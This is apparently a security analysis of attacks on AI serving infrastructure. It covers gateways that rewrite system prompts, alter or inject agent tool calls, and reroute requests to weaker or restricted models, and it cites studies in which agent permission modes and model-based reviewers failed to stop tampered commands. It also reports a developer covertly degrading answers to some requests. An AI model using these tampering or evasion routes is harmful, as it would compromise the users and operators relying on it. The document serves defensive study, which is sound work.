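Most third-party gateways can safely be described as handling only tokens with respect to closed models, because the weights are at another company and the provider key only gives access to the model's answers. On 12 June 2026 the security company Darktrace saw somebody mining cryptocurrency on an Amazon cloud machine named LiteLLM-Proxy. According to KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface*, the machine's role had access to Amazon Bedrock. Permission to call a model on Bedrock lets a thief run up charges, but not download a closed model's files. However,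 if the company also keeps a model it trained itself in the same cloud account, a role that can read all of the account's storage can read that model's weights, even though the gateway never does.

The same question is decisive inside a developer's stack, where the weights are much closer. The gateway's role must not be able to read the storage that holds the weights, grant itself that permission, or assume another role that has it. The gateway should reach the inference workers only through the interface that accepts requests, not the one administrators use to manage them. Even the request interface carries some risk, since the intruder at NEAR AI got into an inference server through a flaw in the software that runs the models.

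Control over software updates needs the same separation. If one account can release new code to both the gateway and the workers, an attacker who steals that account's credentials does not have to cross the network between them. The October attack on LiteLLM shows how this can happen. A key to an experimental tool led to control of every public release because the tool held an owner's access token. Of the components described as handling only tokens, a batch scheduler that shares a machine with the workers fits that description least.

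Limits on outgoing traffic are a useful second barrier. Microsoft recommends that gateways refuse all outbound connections except to the services they need. This rule would probably have stopped the malware of March and October from delivering the data it collected, since both versions sent the data to addresses that gateways had no reason to contact. The rule would also make it harder to send a large file of weights out through a compromised gateway, though answers to customers still have to leave by that route.

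All of these cases concern third-party gateways, related applications or the LiteLLM project itself. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) counts nine disclosed incidents at AI developer platforms in October alone, so the public record is growing quickly. It does not yet appear to include a case in which an intruder reached a frontier developer's weights through the developer's own gateway.

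## Changing what the model is told

A model's behaviour depends on its input as well as its weights, so an attacker without access to the weights can still change how the model behaves. In OpenAI's stack, for example, the API layer assembles the whole prompt, so an intruder there can edit any part of it before the worker starts computing.

### What an intruder can alter

One system prompt usually serves a whole application, so a single edit affects every user. An intruder could delete the prompt, replace it or add a line. If a bank's assistant relies on an instruction not to recommend particular investments, deleting that instruction returns the model to its default behaviour. An added line could make a shopping assistant favour one seller.

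An intruder can also delete parts of the conversation. The model keeps no memory between requests, so a deleted message no longer affects its answers. If the programmer told the coding agent earlier to leave the payments table alone and the intruder deletes that message, the agent continues without the restriction. If the API layer stores the conversation between requests, one edit to the stored copy lasts for the rest of the session.

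Requests carry settings as well as text. One setting, reasoning effort, controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. An attacker who lowers it makes answers to hard questions worse without changing the prompt.

A third-party gateway can make all these changes to what its own users send, but not to the hidden message that the model developer adds later.

Attackers gain by altering other people's requests or by switching off the developer's safety checks. Deleting the system prompt from their own requests doesn't help them, because anyone with an API account can already send a request without one.

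### Why the model cannot check its instructions

The worker receives one sequence of token IDs, in which markers separate the system prompt from the user's text. Training teaches the model to give the system prompt more weight. But the layer that assembles the prompt also writes the markers, so an intruder who controls that layer can insert instructions in exactly the same form as the operator's.

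A password in the genuine prompt would not help, because an intruder who can edit the prompt can also read the password and leave it in place. If the model called an outside tool to verify the prompt, the tool's reply would come back through the same layer, where the intruder could alter it. Any reliable check therefore has to run in ordinary software that the intruder cannot access.

The model can still judge whether an instruction is plausible and may refuse an outrageous one, but an instruction to keep answers short or to prefer a certain supplier looks like many legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that the model accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. It is also more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompts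 that ask it to assert things it knows are false, when it judges the harm to be low. Anthropic was not testing compromised gateways, but an attacker who forged a prompt would benefit from the same tendencies.

### What rests on the prompt and what on training

Anthropic tested this model on the API with no system prompt and on claude.ai, its consumer chat service, with a nearly final version of the system prompt used there. Both tests used the same weights and omitted Anthropic's additional production safeguards, so comparing them gives a fair idea of the prompt's effect.

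| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | No system prompt | With the claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests answered safely | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests refused by mistake | 0% | 0.34% |
| Long conversations about suicide and self-harm handled appropriately | 60% | 94% |
| Long conversations testing child safety handled appropriately | 84% | 100% |

The model gave harmful answers to 5.33% of the harmful requests without the prompt and 0.47% with it, about an elevenfold difference. Training still accounts for most of the protection, because the model answered nearly 95% of these requests safely with no instructions at all. The grading was also strict, and many of the answers counted as harmful discouraged the harmful act but included too much practical detail.

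The prompt matters much more in long conversations about self-harm, where four in ten went wrong without it. That test was small, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points, but the difference between results with and without the prompt is too large to be noise. A hostile prompt would presumably do more damage than a missing one.

Developers specify some behaviour in the prompt partly because they can change a prompt in a day. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous model, Claude Fable 5, reported that responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm had got worse in some respects. Updates to the claude.ai prompt largely fixed this while Anthropic worked on a training fix for later models. Breunig (2026), in *What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt*, describes a "hot fix" for a more trivial fault, overuse of the word "honestly". An attacker who deletes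 the prompt removes these fixes and brings back the faults the developer noticed most recently.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

An accident at Anthropic shows how much such changes can matter and how hard they are to find. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints about the company's coding agent to three product changes that Anthropic made itself. They affected Claude Code and two related products, but did not affect the API or the weights.

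Claude Code made all three changes through ordinary parts of a request. It sent the effort level as a setting, used a header to ask the API to delete old reasoning, and put the new instruction in its system prompt. Anyone who controlled a gateway between Claude Code and the API could have made the same changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking sometimes made it appear frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change inside the product, but users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Most users stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find, so whoever controls a default controls what most customers experience. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

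The second change, on 26 March, was meant to delete older reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, but a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. The agent kept working but increasingly lost the record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices. The deletions also caused prefix cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their allowances faster than expected.

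This bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations to measure the effect of removing individual lines from the prompt. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

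A customer would struggle to measure a drop that small. Suppose an agent succeeds at 70% of its tasks and an altered prompt lowers this to 67%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the customer needs about 3,800 tasks from before the change and 3,800 from after it. The hypothetical customer who sends 2,000 requests a day would run 20 tasks a day at 100 requests each, so collecting each set would take about six months. A developer can detect the drop with far fewer tasks by running the same ones with both prompts.

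Larger changes are easier to detect. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first. This fits the causes Anthropic later identified, although Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in the audit. Customers who keep such records can compare the model's current behaviour with its past behaviour. According to InfoQ, some customers also asked Anthropic to tell them whenever it changes the system prompt.

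Anthropic's engineers could look for the cause among their company's own changes. Even so, the changes responsible overlapped and affected different users at different times, which made the resulting complaints hard to distinguish from the usual ones. An intruder's edit might not appear in any release history, and the intruder could limit it to one customer.

### Grok in 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had three public failures in 2025 involving the instructions given to its chatbot Grok. By xAI's own account, two came from edits that nobody had properly authorised and the third from a faulty update.

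In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed it after users pointed it out. According to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change.

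In May, Grok's reply bot on the social network X began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement that somebody made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the edit had bypassed its review process, but did not say who made it or how.

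Grok generated a reply blaming a rogue employee, but that isn't evidence of who edited its prompt, because a model has no way to detect this. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers 24 hours a day.

The July failure had a different cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July changed code that feeds into the bot and brought back old instructions. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI's engineers tested the instructions piece by piece and identified three lines as the main cause. These told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and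 to reply like a human while keeping the exchange engaging. As a result, Grok echoed extremist posts in the same thread.

xAI also changed Grok's instructions on purpose around this time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports an instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. A week later the company adjusted the prompts of Grok 4, its newest model, because the model had been looking up Musk's opinions when users asked for its own, as Willison (2025) records. These were company decisions, whatever one thinks of them.

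Public cases like these are probably a skewed sample. Grok answers in public, so in May and July anyone reading its replies could see that something was wrong. An instruction that nudged a private business assistant towards one supplier would attract far less attention.

### Two cases from 2026

An attacker who can edit the database from which an application loads its system prompt can change the prompt without intercepting requests. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how, in February, the security company's testing agent gained read and write access to the database behind Lilli, an AI assistant for employees of the consulting firm McKinsey. The database held Lilli's system prompts, and the agent found 95 configurations covering 12 types of model. CodeWall concludes that an attacker could have rewritten the prompts, but it does not report changing any.

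McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours and found no evidence of access to client data. The statement does not mention prompts. CodeWall told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended CodeWall's account before publication, which makes the claim about the prompts more credible. A database can record every write, though many operators may not have turned that on, so CodeWall goes too far when it says that a modified prompt leaves no log trail.

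The other case was a developer's policy, in which Anthropic covertly weakened Claude Fable 5's answers to requests about building frontier AI systems when it released the model on 9 June. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. In the hypothetical service, that share would be 3,000 of the 10 million daily requests.

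*Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists steering vectors, small amounts of additional training and changes to the prompt among the methods. The first two act on the model's computation, so an attacker would need access to the inference worker to use them, but could change the prompt from a token-only tier.

Critics called the policy secret sabotage, and Anthropic apologised within a day or so of the release. It replaced the hidden limits with a visible safeguard that sends the affected requests to an Opus model. Users had learned of the original policy from Anthropic's 319-page system card, but they would get no such disclosure from an intruder who weakened the same small share of answers.

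### Safety checks outside the model

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so the differences between them lie entirely outside the weights. Fable is available to the public and has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic relaxes some of those safeguards in Mythos, which is available only to vetted people and organisations.

OpenAI's classifiers depend on the API layer, so they don't protect against an intruder there, who controls both the text they receive and what happens after they return their results. Anthropic doesn't say which components run each of its safeguards, but if they depend on a similar layer, an intruder there could get something close to the restricted version of the model without copying any weights.

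In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. Much of the evidence came from a version that also lacked the training to refuse harmful requests. Compromising the gateway would not remove that training, so an attacker would gain less than those tests suggest.

Anthropic measured the 94.67% in the table with no system prompt and no additional safeguards, so it is a rough guide to what remains. Mythos 5.1 also refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as recent Claude models. But Anthropic's reviewers found that it sometimes relaxed a refusal later in a conversation and was somewhat more open than Mythos 5 to framings that made a harmful request seem legitimate. An intruder who writes the system prompt can supply such a framing.

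An attacker who compromises a third-party gateway can switch off any checks that the gateway's operator added, such as a company's filter for customer data, but not the checks that the model developer runs closer to the model. Model developers can reduce their dependence on the API layer by running some checks on the inference workers and letting a worker stop generating when a check fails.

### Controls on prompt changes

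xAI had a review process in both February and May 2025. Reviewers missed the first edit, and the second went around them. A rule that somebody must approve each change is therefore not enough if an employee can still edit the live prompt directly. The serving software should load only versions that the review process has released, and nobody should be able to both write and release a change alone.

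Reviewers also have to check the final prompt that the software assembles. In July, an update to surrounding code brought back old instructions, which a reviewer might never have seen by looking only at edits to the current prompt file. Published prompts can also omit instructions that the model receives. Willison found that one of the lines xAI blamed was missing from the prompt history that the company published and updated by hand. He recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live.

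A developer can detect later changes to a system prompt by storing its hash when reviewers approve it. Changing even one character of the prompt gives a different hash. Software on the inference worker hashes the system prompt it receives and compares the result with the stored hash. The comparison has to happen on the worker because an intruder in the prompt-assembly layer could falsely report the approved hash. Parts of the prompt that change with every request, such as the date, have to be handled separately to avoid constant false alarms. The approved hashes must also be stored where the intruder can't edit them.

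A matching hash shows that the prompt is the approved one, but the approved one may still be bad. After April, Anthropic committed to running a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continuing to test the effect of individual lines. It also promised a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might reduce the model's intelligence. The 3% drop is a good reason to test broadly, since several weeks of narrower tests had missed it.

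Customers can't use any of these measures to detect whether a third-party gateway changed their requests. Asking the model to repeat its instructions is a weak test, because the gateway can also alter the answer. A better test is for the worker to return a hash of what it received, which the customer's software compares with a hash of what it sent. The hash must cover the conversation history and the settings, so that deleting a message or lowering the effort level changes it. Developers also add their own text, so the worker should hash the customer's part separately. The worker must also sign its hash with a key that the gateway doesn't hold, or the gateway could replace the hash with the one the customer expects.

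## Changing what the model answered

An intruder who edits the answer instead of the prompt avoids the risk that the model will refuse the new instruction as implausible. The worker still receives the right prompt and computes the right answer, but the customer's software receives the altered one.

A person may notice something odd in an altered answer, but software will often carry out an altered tool call without checking it.

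### A changed invitation

Suppose an office manager asks an assistant to invite Priya from accounts to Thursday's budget meeting and attach the draft budget. The model produces a sentence for the manager to read and a tool call that gives the calendar program the time, the file and Priya's address. An intruder at the gateway replaces only the address. The call is still valid, so the calendar program sends the draft budget to a stranger, while the manager reads that Priya has been invited.

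The intruder did not need the manager's calendar password, because the calendar program already had permission to send invitations and treated the altered call as the model's decision. An intruder could also change the account number in a call to a payment tool, or the temperature in a call to a building's heating controls. A coding agent gives an intruder much more access, because its shell commands run with the programmer's permissions and can read files, use stored keys and install software.

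Altering tool calls gives an attacker the most direct effect available from a token-only tier. Stolen prompts and keys are useless until someone exploits them, but a changed command takes effect as soon as the agent runs it, possibly on a machine the attacker can't otherwise reach. The attacker can also replace a refusal with a tool call, so a client may receive a command to delete a database even though the model refused to do so.

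*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to what customers agree to when they set up a gateway. Customers intend to let the gateway read their traffic, but because nothing ties an answer to the model that produced it, they also let the gateway control what their agents do. Among the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, the researchers found 25 in which a custom gateway would make sense, and 23 of those accept the user's own key or a custom address.

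### What 428 gateways did

The main field evidence comes from Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 gateways from sellers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify shops. They also collected 400 free ones from public communities.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a commentary on the full paper, describes how the researchers tested each gateway. They opened an account with it and ran a coding agent through it on realistic tasks. They executed every returned tool call in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they could watch for network connections and file changes. They counted a gateway as injecting malicious code only if it had rewritten a tool call into an attacker-controlled command or software package.

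| What happened | 28 paid gateways | 400 free gateways |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Gateway did so only under certain conditions (included in the row above) | 0 | 2 |
| Somebody used a planted Amazon cloud key after it passed through | 0 | 17 |
| Somebody emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

About 2% of the free gateways injected code, as did one of the 28 paid gateways (3.6%). With so few paid gateways, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 18%, so the study can't show whether paying makes a customer safer. The total of nine is a minimum, because other gateways may have injected code only under conditions that the researchers never met. The two gateways known to act only under certain conditions would have passed a short test.

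The last two rows of the table cover a different attack, in which the gateway changes nothing and somebody later uses a copied secret. The wallet held less than $50, so the theft matters only as proof that somebody was looking. As in the Dragos study, this method misses thieves who copied a key but never used it.

It also can't always identify the thief. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* points out that a request may pass through several gateways, and the customer chose only the first. Some of the 17 gateways may therefore have been honest resellers that bought access from a dishonest one.

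A newer study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), screened 3,332 answers to coding and setup questions and confirmed no injected code or other malicious additions. The study tested 20 gateways that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, collecting answers in two rounds 11 to 18 days apart.

This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' result. If 2.1% of gateways inject code, a random sample of 20 has about a two-in-three chance of containing none that do. Wu and colleagues also chose services with a public website, published prices and payment by card or PayPal, which probably excluded less reputable services. Their requests were harmless and self-contained, with no passwords or long agent sessions, so an attacker had little reason to act.

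A smaller problem appeared in the first round of tests, when four gateways returned tool calls even though the requests had explicitly disabled tools. Of the 30 calls, 24 came from one gateway, and all 30 named a dummy tool that did nothing. The official APIs returned none, and neither did any gateway in the second round. The cause could have been the gateway, the model behind it or a faulty conversion between formats.

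### A leaked key and forty decoys

A gateway can become dangerous even if its operator is not malicious. To test this, Liu and colleagues posted one of their OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that gateway operators use. Strangers generated 100 million tokens with the key, and the traffic included more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers could not tell whether gateway operators or someone further along a chain had used the key.

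They also set up weakly secured decoy gateways on 20 domains and 20 network addresses. According to Help Net Security, the decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses, and other services then began sending real customers' traffic through them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and 13 gigabytes of text. The traffic included 440 Codex sessions, from 398 projects or machines, that exposed 99 credentials.

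In all 440 sessions, whoever ran the decoy could have altered a shell command. In 401 of them, or 91%, the user had set the agent to run commands without asking. These users had probably never heard of the decoys, because they had chosen a different gateway that forwarded their requests to them. The researchers kept only summary data and hashes, but a criminal in the same position could have run commands on hundreds of machines.

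The 91% figure probably doesn't apply to coding agents in general, because people whose traffic ends up on an unsecured server through a chain of resellers may well be less careful than the average company.

### From an altered answer to an executed command

Liu and colleagues built their own gateway and connected four agent programs to it, including Codex and Claude Code, to test how client software handles tampered answers. None of the four checked whether an answer had changed on the way. The altered tool calls arrived in a valid form at least 99.6% of the time, though a permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped them from running.

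Fu and colleagues measured that last step by recording coding agents as they worked on three real bug reports, then replaying the recordings with one harmful tool call inserted at a random point. They wrote 400 such calls, 100 each for running malicious code, writing faulty code, leaking private data and adding compromised software packages. They tried each call on all three tasks, making 1,200 runs per configuration.

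The four agents were Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. Without added mitigations, they blocked no injected calls in any of the four versions of the attack, which ranged from crude to subtle.

All ten permission settings tested across the four agents scored zero, including those that weren't fully automatic. Claude Code's planning mode, for example, is supposed to be read-only, but in these tests the restriction was part of the prompt. It could influence what the model wrote, but it could not stop the client from running a command the model never wrote. Some settings added an automatic review, but the review requests travelled through the same compromised gateway.

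Fu and colleagues didn't test the setting in which a person approves each command, so the result of 0 out of 1,200 doesn't show that an attentive user would be helpless. They also used only three tasks and ran each combination once. Even so, the result held across agents and settings, which makes it hard to attribute to chance.

A user who judges an agent by its results might not notice the injections. In a test of Claude Code with four different models, they lowered the task success rate by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points. In the earlier example of an altered prompt, detecting a drop of 3 points took thousands of tasks.

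Software tests don't reliably reveal the change either. Luo and colleagues altered bug fixes for Django, a widely used web framework, so that they still worked but contained a security flaw. The altered fixes failed a hidden security test 69% of the time, compared with 10.5% for unaltered ones. They still passed the project's public tests about half the time, compared with roughly 60% for unaltered fixes. This experiment was small, with 60 cases from 12 bugs and five models. In a larger set of programming exercises, 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed the public tests contained the security flaw.

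The same researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 on simulated banking tasks. Tampering achieved the attacker's goal in 81% of cases. They then added four published defences for agents, one at a time. None brought the rate below 75% once the attacker had adapted.

### What checks on the customer's side catch

Customers can check tool calls before running them. The two teams tested three kinds of check. An allowlist permits only named websites and software packages. Anomaly screening scores each call for suspicious features. In a model review, a second model reads the task and the recent tool calls and judges whether the next one should run.

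| Check | Tested by | Altered calls caught | Cost in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Liu and colleagues | 100%, but 0% when the attacker knew the rules | 1% of harmless commands blocked |
| Anomaly screening | Liu and colleagues | 89% of plain changes, about half of subtler ones | 6.7% of harmless commands flagged |
| Allowlist | Fu and colleagues | 31% to 44% | 30% to 44% of all blocked calls were harmless |
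| Model review | Fu and colleagues | 39% to 64% | 9% to 53% of all blocked calls were harmless |

The two allowlist results differ mostly because the papers tested different attacks. Liu and colleagues generated attacks that fetched something from an unlisted site or installed an unlisted package, which is what their allowlist blocks. A quarter of Fu and colleagues' attacks consisted of faulty code, which often involves neither a website nor a package. An allowlist is worth having because it takes little effort and stops the simplest attacks completely, but the 100% result is a poor guide to how well it would stop more sophisticated ones.

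Model review did better on average, but results varied a lot by reviewer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro caught 64% of the crudest attacks. Qwen3.6-Plus did best against the three subtler versions, catching about 51%. In these tests, the reviewers connected directly to their provider, bypassing the compromised gateway. Without that connection, they could have done no better than the agents' own review features.

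If a reviewer catches half of all altered calls and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes five attempts has a 97% chance of getting at least one through. The reviewer has the same chance of catching at least one, but this helps the customer only if someone recognises the altered call as tampering and stops using the gateway, rather than assuming the model made a strange mistake.

False alarms make this less likely. If each of the hypothetical customer's 2,000 daily requests produces one tool call, anomaly screening would flag about 134 harmless calls a day. When Liu and colleagues tightened the screening to a 1% false-alarm rate in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, it caught only 43.5% of the plain changes and almost none of the swapped software packages.

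Liu and colleagues' third measure was a log of every request and response that nobody can edit afterwards. Each entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes, so this customer would need about 2.5 megabytes a day. The log lets the customer work out later which sessions went through a bad gateway and which keys to replace, but it doesn't prevent attacks.

### Why better training would not help

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and resist hidden instructions. This training affects the tokens that the model generates, but the intruder changes them afterwards, so even a perfectly trained model would leave the customer just as exposed. Consistent with this, Fu and colleagues found a defence rate of zero whichever of the four models the agent used.

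Luo and colleagues compared tampering with prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that the model reads. On a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, injection redirected the agents in 43% of cases when the instructions were in the prompt and 28% when they were in a tool's output. Changing the model's answer after it was generated succeeded in 89%. The researchers warn that the comparison isn't like for like, because injection works only if the model follows the attacker's instructions, while tampering bypasses the model. Still, the gap suggests that the models' resistance to those instructions stopped many injections.

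Checking the content of an answer can find commands that look harmful, but it can't establish whether the model or an intruder wrote them. The altered invitation contains an ordinary email address, and the model could have produced exactly the same tool call if the manager had asked to invite that person. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the best content detector found 30% of the altered programming exercises and 9% of the altered Django fixes, with false alarms limited to 5%.

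This argument is sound, but customers don't always need to know where a tool call came from. If the calendar program sends files only to addresses inside the company, the stranger never gets the budget, no matter who wrote the call. A payment program can ask the user to confirm the recipient on a screen that the gateway doesn't control. Wu and colleagues recommend that client software enforce its own tool permissions, which would have stopped all 30 unwanted calls they received. Rules like these also protect against the model's own mistakes.

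Checks on an agent's actions work best when the legitimate actions are few and easy to list. A coding agent has to be able to edit almost any file in a project, so no simple rule separates a good edit from a bad one. Proving that an answer came from the model requires either something an intruder can't forge, such as a signature from the model's provider, or a gateway that keeps the text inside an enclave, as Xie and colleagues propose.

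### Whether evidence from resellers carries over

Liu and colleagues' rates for resellers, such as strangers selling cheap access on Taobao, are weak evidence about the gateway of a company like OpenAI or Anthropic. The study did not test enterprise or invitation-only gateways, and two open-source programs accounted for most of the free ones. The operator of a bad reseller can decide to alter answers, whereas at a model developer an outsider would first have to break in, or an employee would have to get past the company's controls. The 2% figure does not estimate how often either happens, and no published case appears to involve an intruder altering answers inside a frontier developer's own gateway.

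The experiments on client software generalize much better. The agents accepted altered tool calls because the calls were valid and arrived over the expected connection, and neither fact depends on who runs the gateway. Luo and colleagues therefore apply their conclusion to self-hosted and enterprise gateways as well as commercial resellers. The attacks on LiteLLM's users showed that an operator's good intentions don't make a gateway safe.

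Luo and colleagues treat a direct connection to the developer as safe because nobody sits between the agent and the model. That is true of the network, but an attacker inside the developer's own stack could alter the answer. The customer would still see the developer's genuine certificate, and so would have less reason for suspicion than someone using an unknown reseller.

An intruder in that position would also have far more answers to choose from. If the hypothetical service spreads its 10 million daily requests over fifty gateway machines, each machine relays 200,000 answers a day. Many of these answers would be tool calls for agents that run commands automatically, and the intruder could wait for a single valuable one.

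Unlike a reseller's customer, the developer controls both ends of the path inside its stack, so it can compare hashes, as with system prompts. It compares the hash of each answer on the inference worker with the hash of what leaves the gateway, after allowing for legitimate changes such as reformatting. The second hash has to be computed outside the gateway.

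## Sending requests to a different model version

Model substitution means answering a request with a model or version other than the one named and billed. An attacker who controls the routing can do this without altering the prompt or the worker's answer.

### From a name to a server

The model name in a request is only a label. Several programs translate it, one after another, into particular weights on a particular machine.

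The client software supplies the model name, either chosen by the user or set by default. A third-party gateway may then reinterpret it. Vercel's *Claude Sonnet 4*, for example, describes how the company's gateway uses a single name for one of Anthropic's models and sends each request to whichever provider is available.

The model developer's API layer looks up the model name in the request. Many names are aliases, short names that the developer can point at a newer version without customers having to change the name they use. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for developers who use its most restricted models, warns that the model an alias refers to can change and depends on the access OpenAI has approved. Using a model's name in a request doesn't by itself grant access to that model.

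The router then matches the version to a pool of servers, and a load balancer picks one server from the pool. Sometimes the router splits traffic between versions, as in the Gateway API Inference Extension. Two pools can run the same version with different settings, such as one for ordinary prompts and one for very long ones. Finally, the serving software writes a model name into the response.

An intruder could redirect requests by editing the client's default model, the gateway's list of providers, the alias table, the routing rules or the list of servers in a pool. Requests changed in a third-party gateway must still pass the developer's permission check, so an intruder there can ask only for models that the gateway's accounts may use. An intruder who edits routing rules applied after that check can send an approved request to any pool that will accept it. If the rules can depend on the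 account, the intruder can also limit the change to one customer.

Customers can request a dated model version instead of an alias, which protects them from the developer's ordinary updates but not from an intruder who can rewrite the model name in a request or the rules for routing it.

Operators may not notice the change either. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) points out that current monitoring frameworks for agents do not record routing decisions, although doing so would help to reveal silent downgrades.

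### What an attacker could gain

| Gain | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker answers for a chosen victim | Routing faults and safety rules have given some customers worse answers | An intruder doing this on purpose |
| An older or weaker version with known faults | Researchers have steered routers towards weaker models with specially written prompts | An intruder doing it by editing the routing |
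| Use of a restricted version | Outsiders used a restricted Anthropic model through a vendor's environment | A compromised router as the way in |
| A cheap model sold at a high price | An audit found signs of this at three resellers | An intruder profiting from it in somebody else's gateway |

Most research on attacking routers concerns outsiders who can only send prompts. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) defines "control plane integrity" as the property that such prompts cannot subvert the router's decisions. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attackers' aims into raising costs, lowering quality and getting past safeguards. An intruder who controls the router can pursue all three without crafting prompts to manipulate its decisions.

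The same paper pairs GPT-4o with Mixtral-8x7B, a smaller open model. GPT-4o solved 58 of 100 grade-school maths problems and Mixtral solved 14. On 250 harmful prompts, most of them written to defeat safety training, the attacks succeeded 10.4% of the time against GPT-4o and 76% against Mixtral. Both models are old now, and a developer's current models probably differ less from one another, but a router that can reach both a strong and a weak model can greatly affect quality and safety.

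An attacker might send a company's coding agent's requests to a weaker model so that the agent misses security flaws a better model would catch. The request and the answer would both be genuine, so the customer would see only that the assistant was performing worse than usual. An intruder in a third-party gateway could also raise the operator's bill by sending simple requests to the most expensive model available.

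Developers fix faults from one version to the next, so a trick that fails on the current version may still work on an older one. But an older version can also be stricter. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide to OpenAI's coding agent, describes GPT-5.2 as stricter about security work than the newer models it substituted for. The attacker would also need a worker that still has the older version loaded.

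**Restricted versions.** In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered to only a few companies because the model could help with cyberattacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement. As evidence, they provided screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg's source said they had not used the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic told SiliconANGLE (2026) that it was investigating reported access through a third-party vendor's environment.

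How the group got in is less certain. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a report that they guessed where the model was located. *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) quotes a commentator who says they reportedly just changed a model name. If so, they wouldn't have needed to compromise a router, because the vendor's environment had permission to use the model and didn't check which of its users were asking for it.

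An intruder who controls a component that runs after the permission check could achieve much the same thing by sending an ordinary, approved request to the restricted pool. The pool can prevent this by checking the customer's permission again. OpenAI requires customers of GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted cybersecurity model, to register the network addresses they will use, but this helps only if the intruder doesn't control the component that checks the address.

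The attacker's gain also depends on how the restricted model differs from the public one. For example, moving a request from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Mythos 5.1 would change only the safeguards.

### Rerouting as an everyday tool

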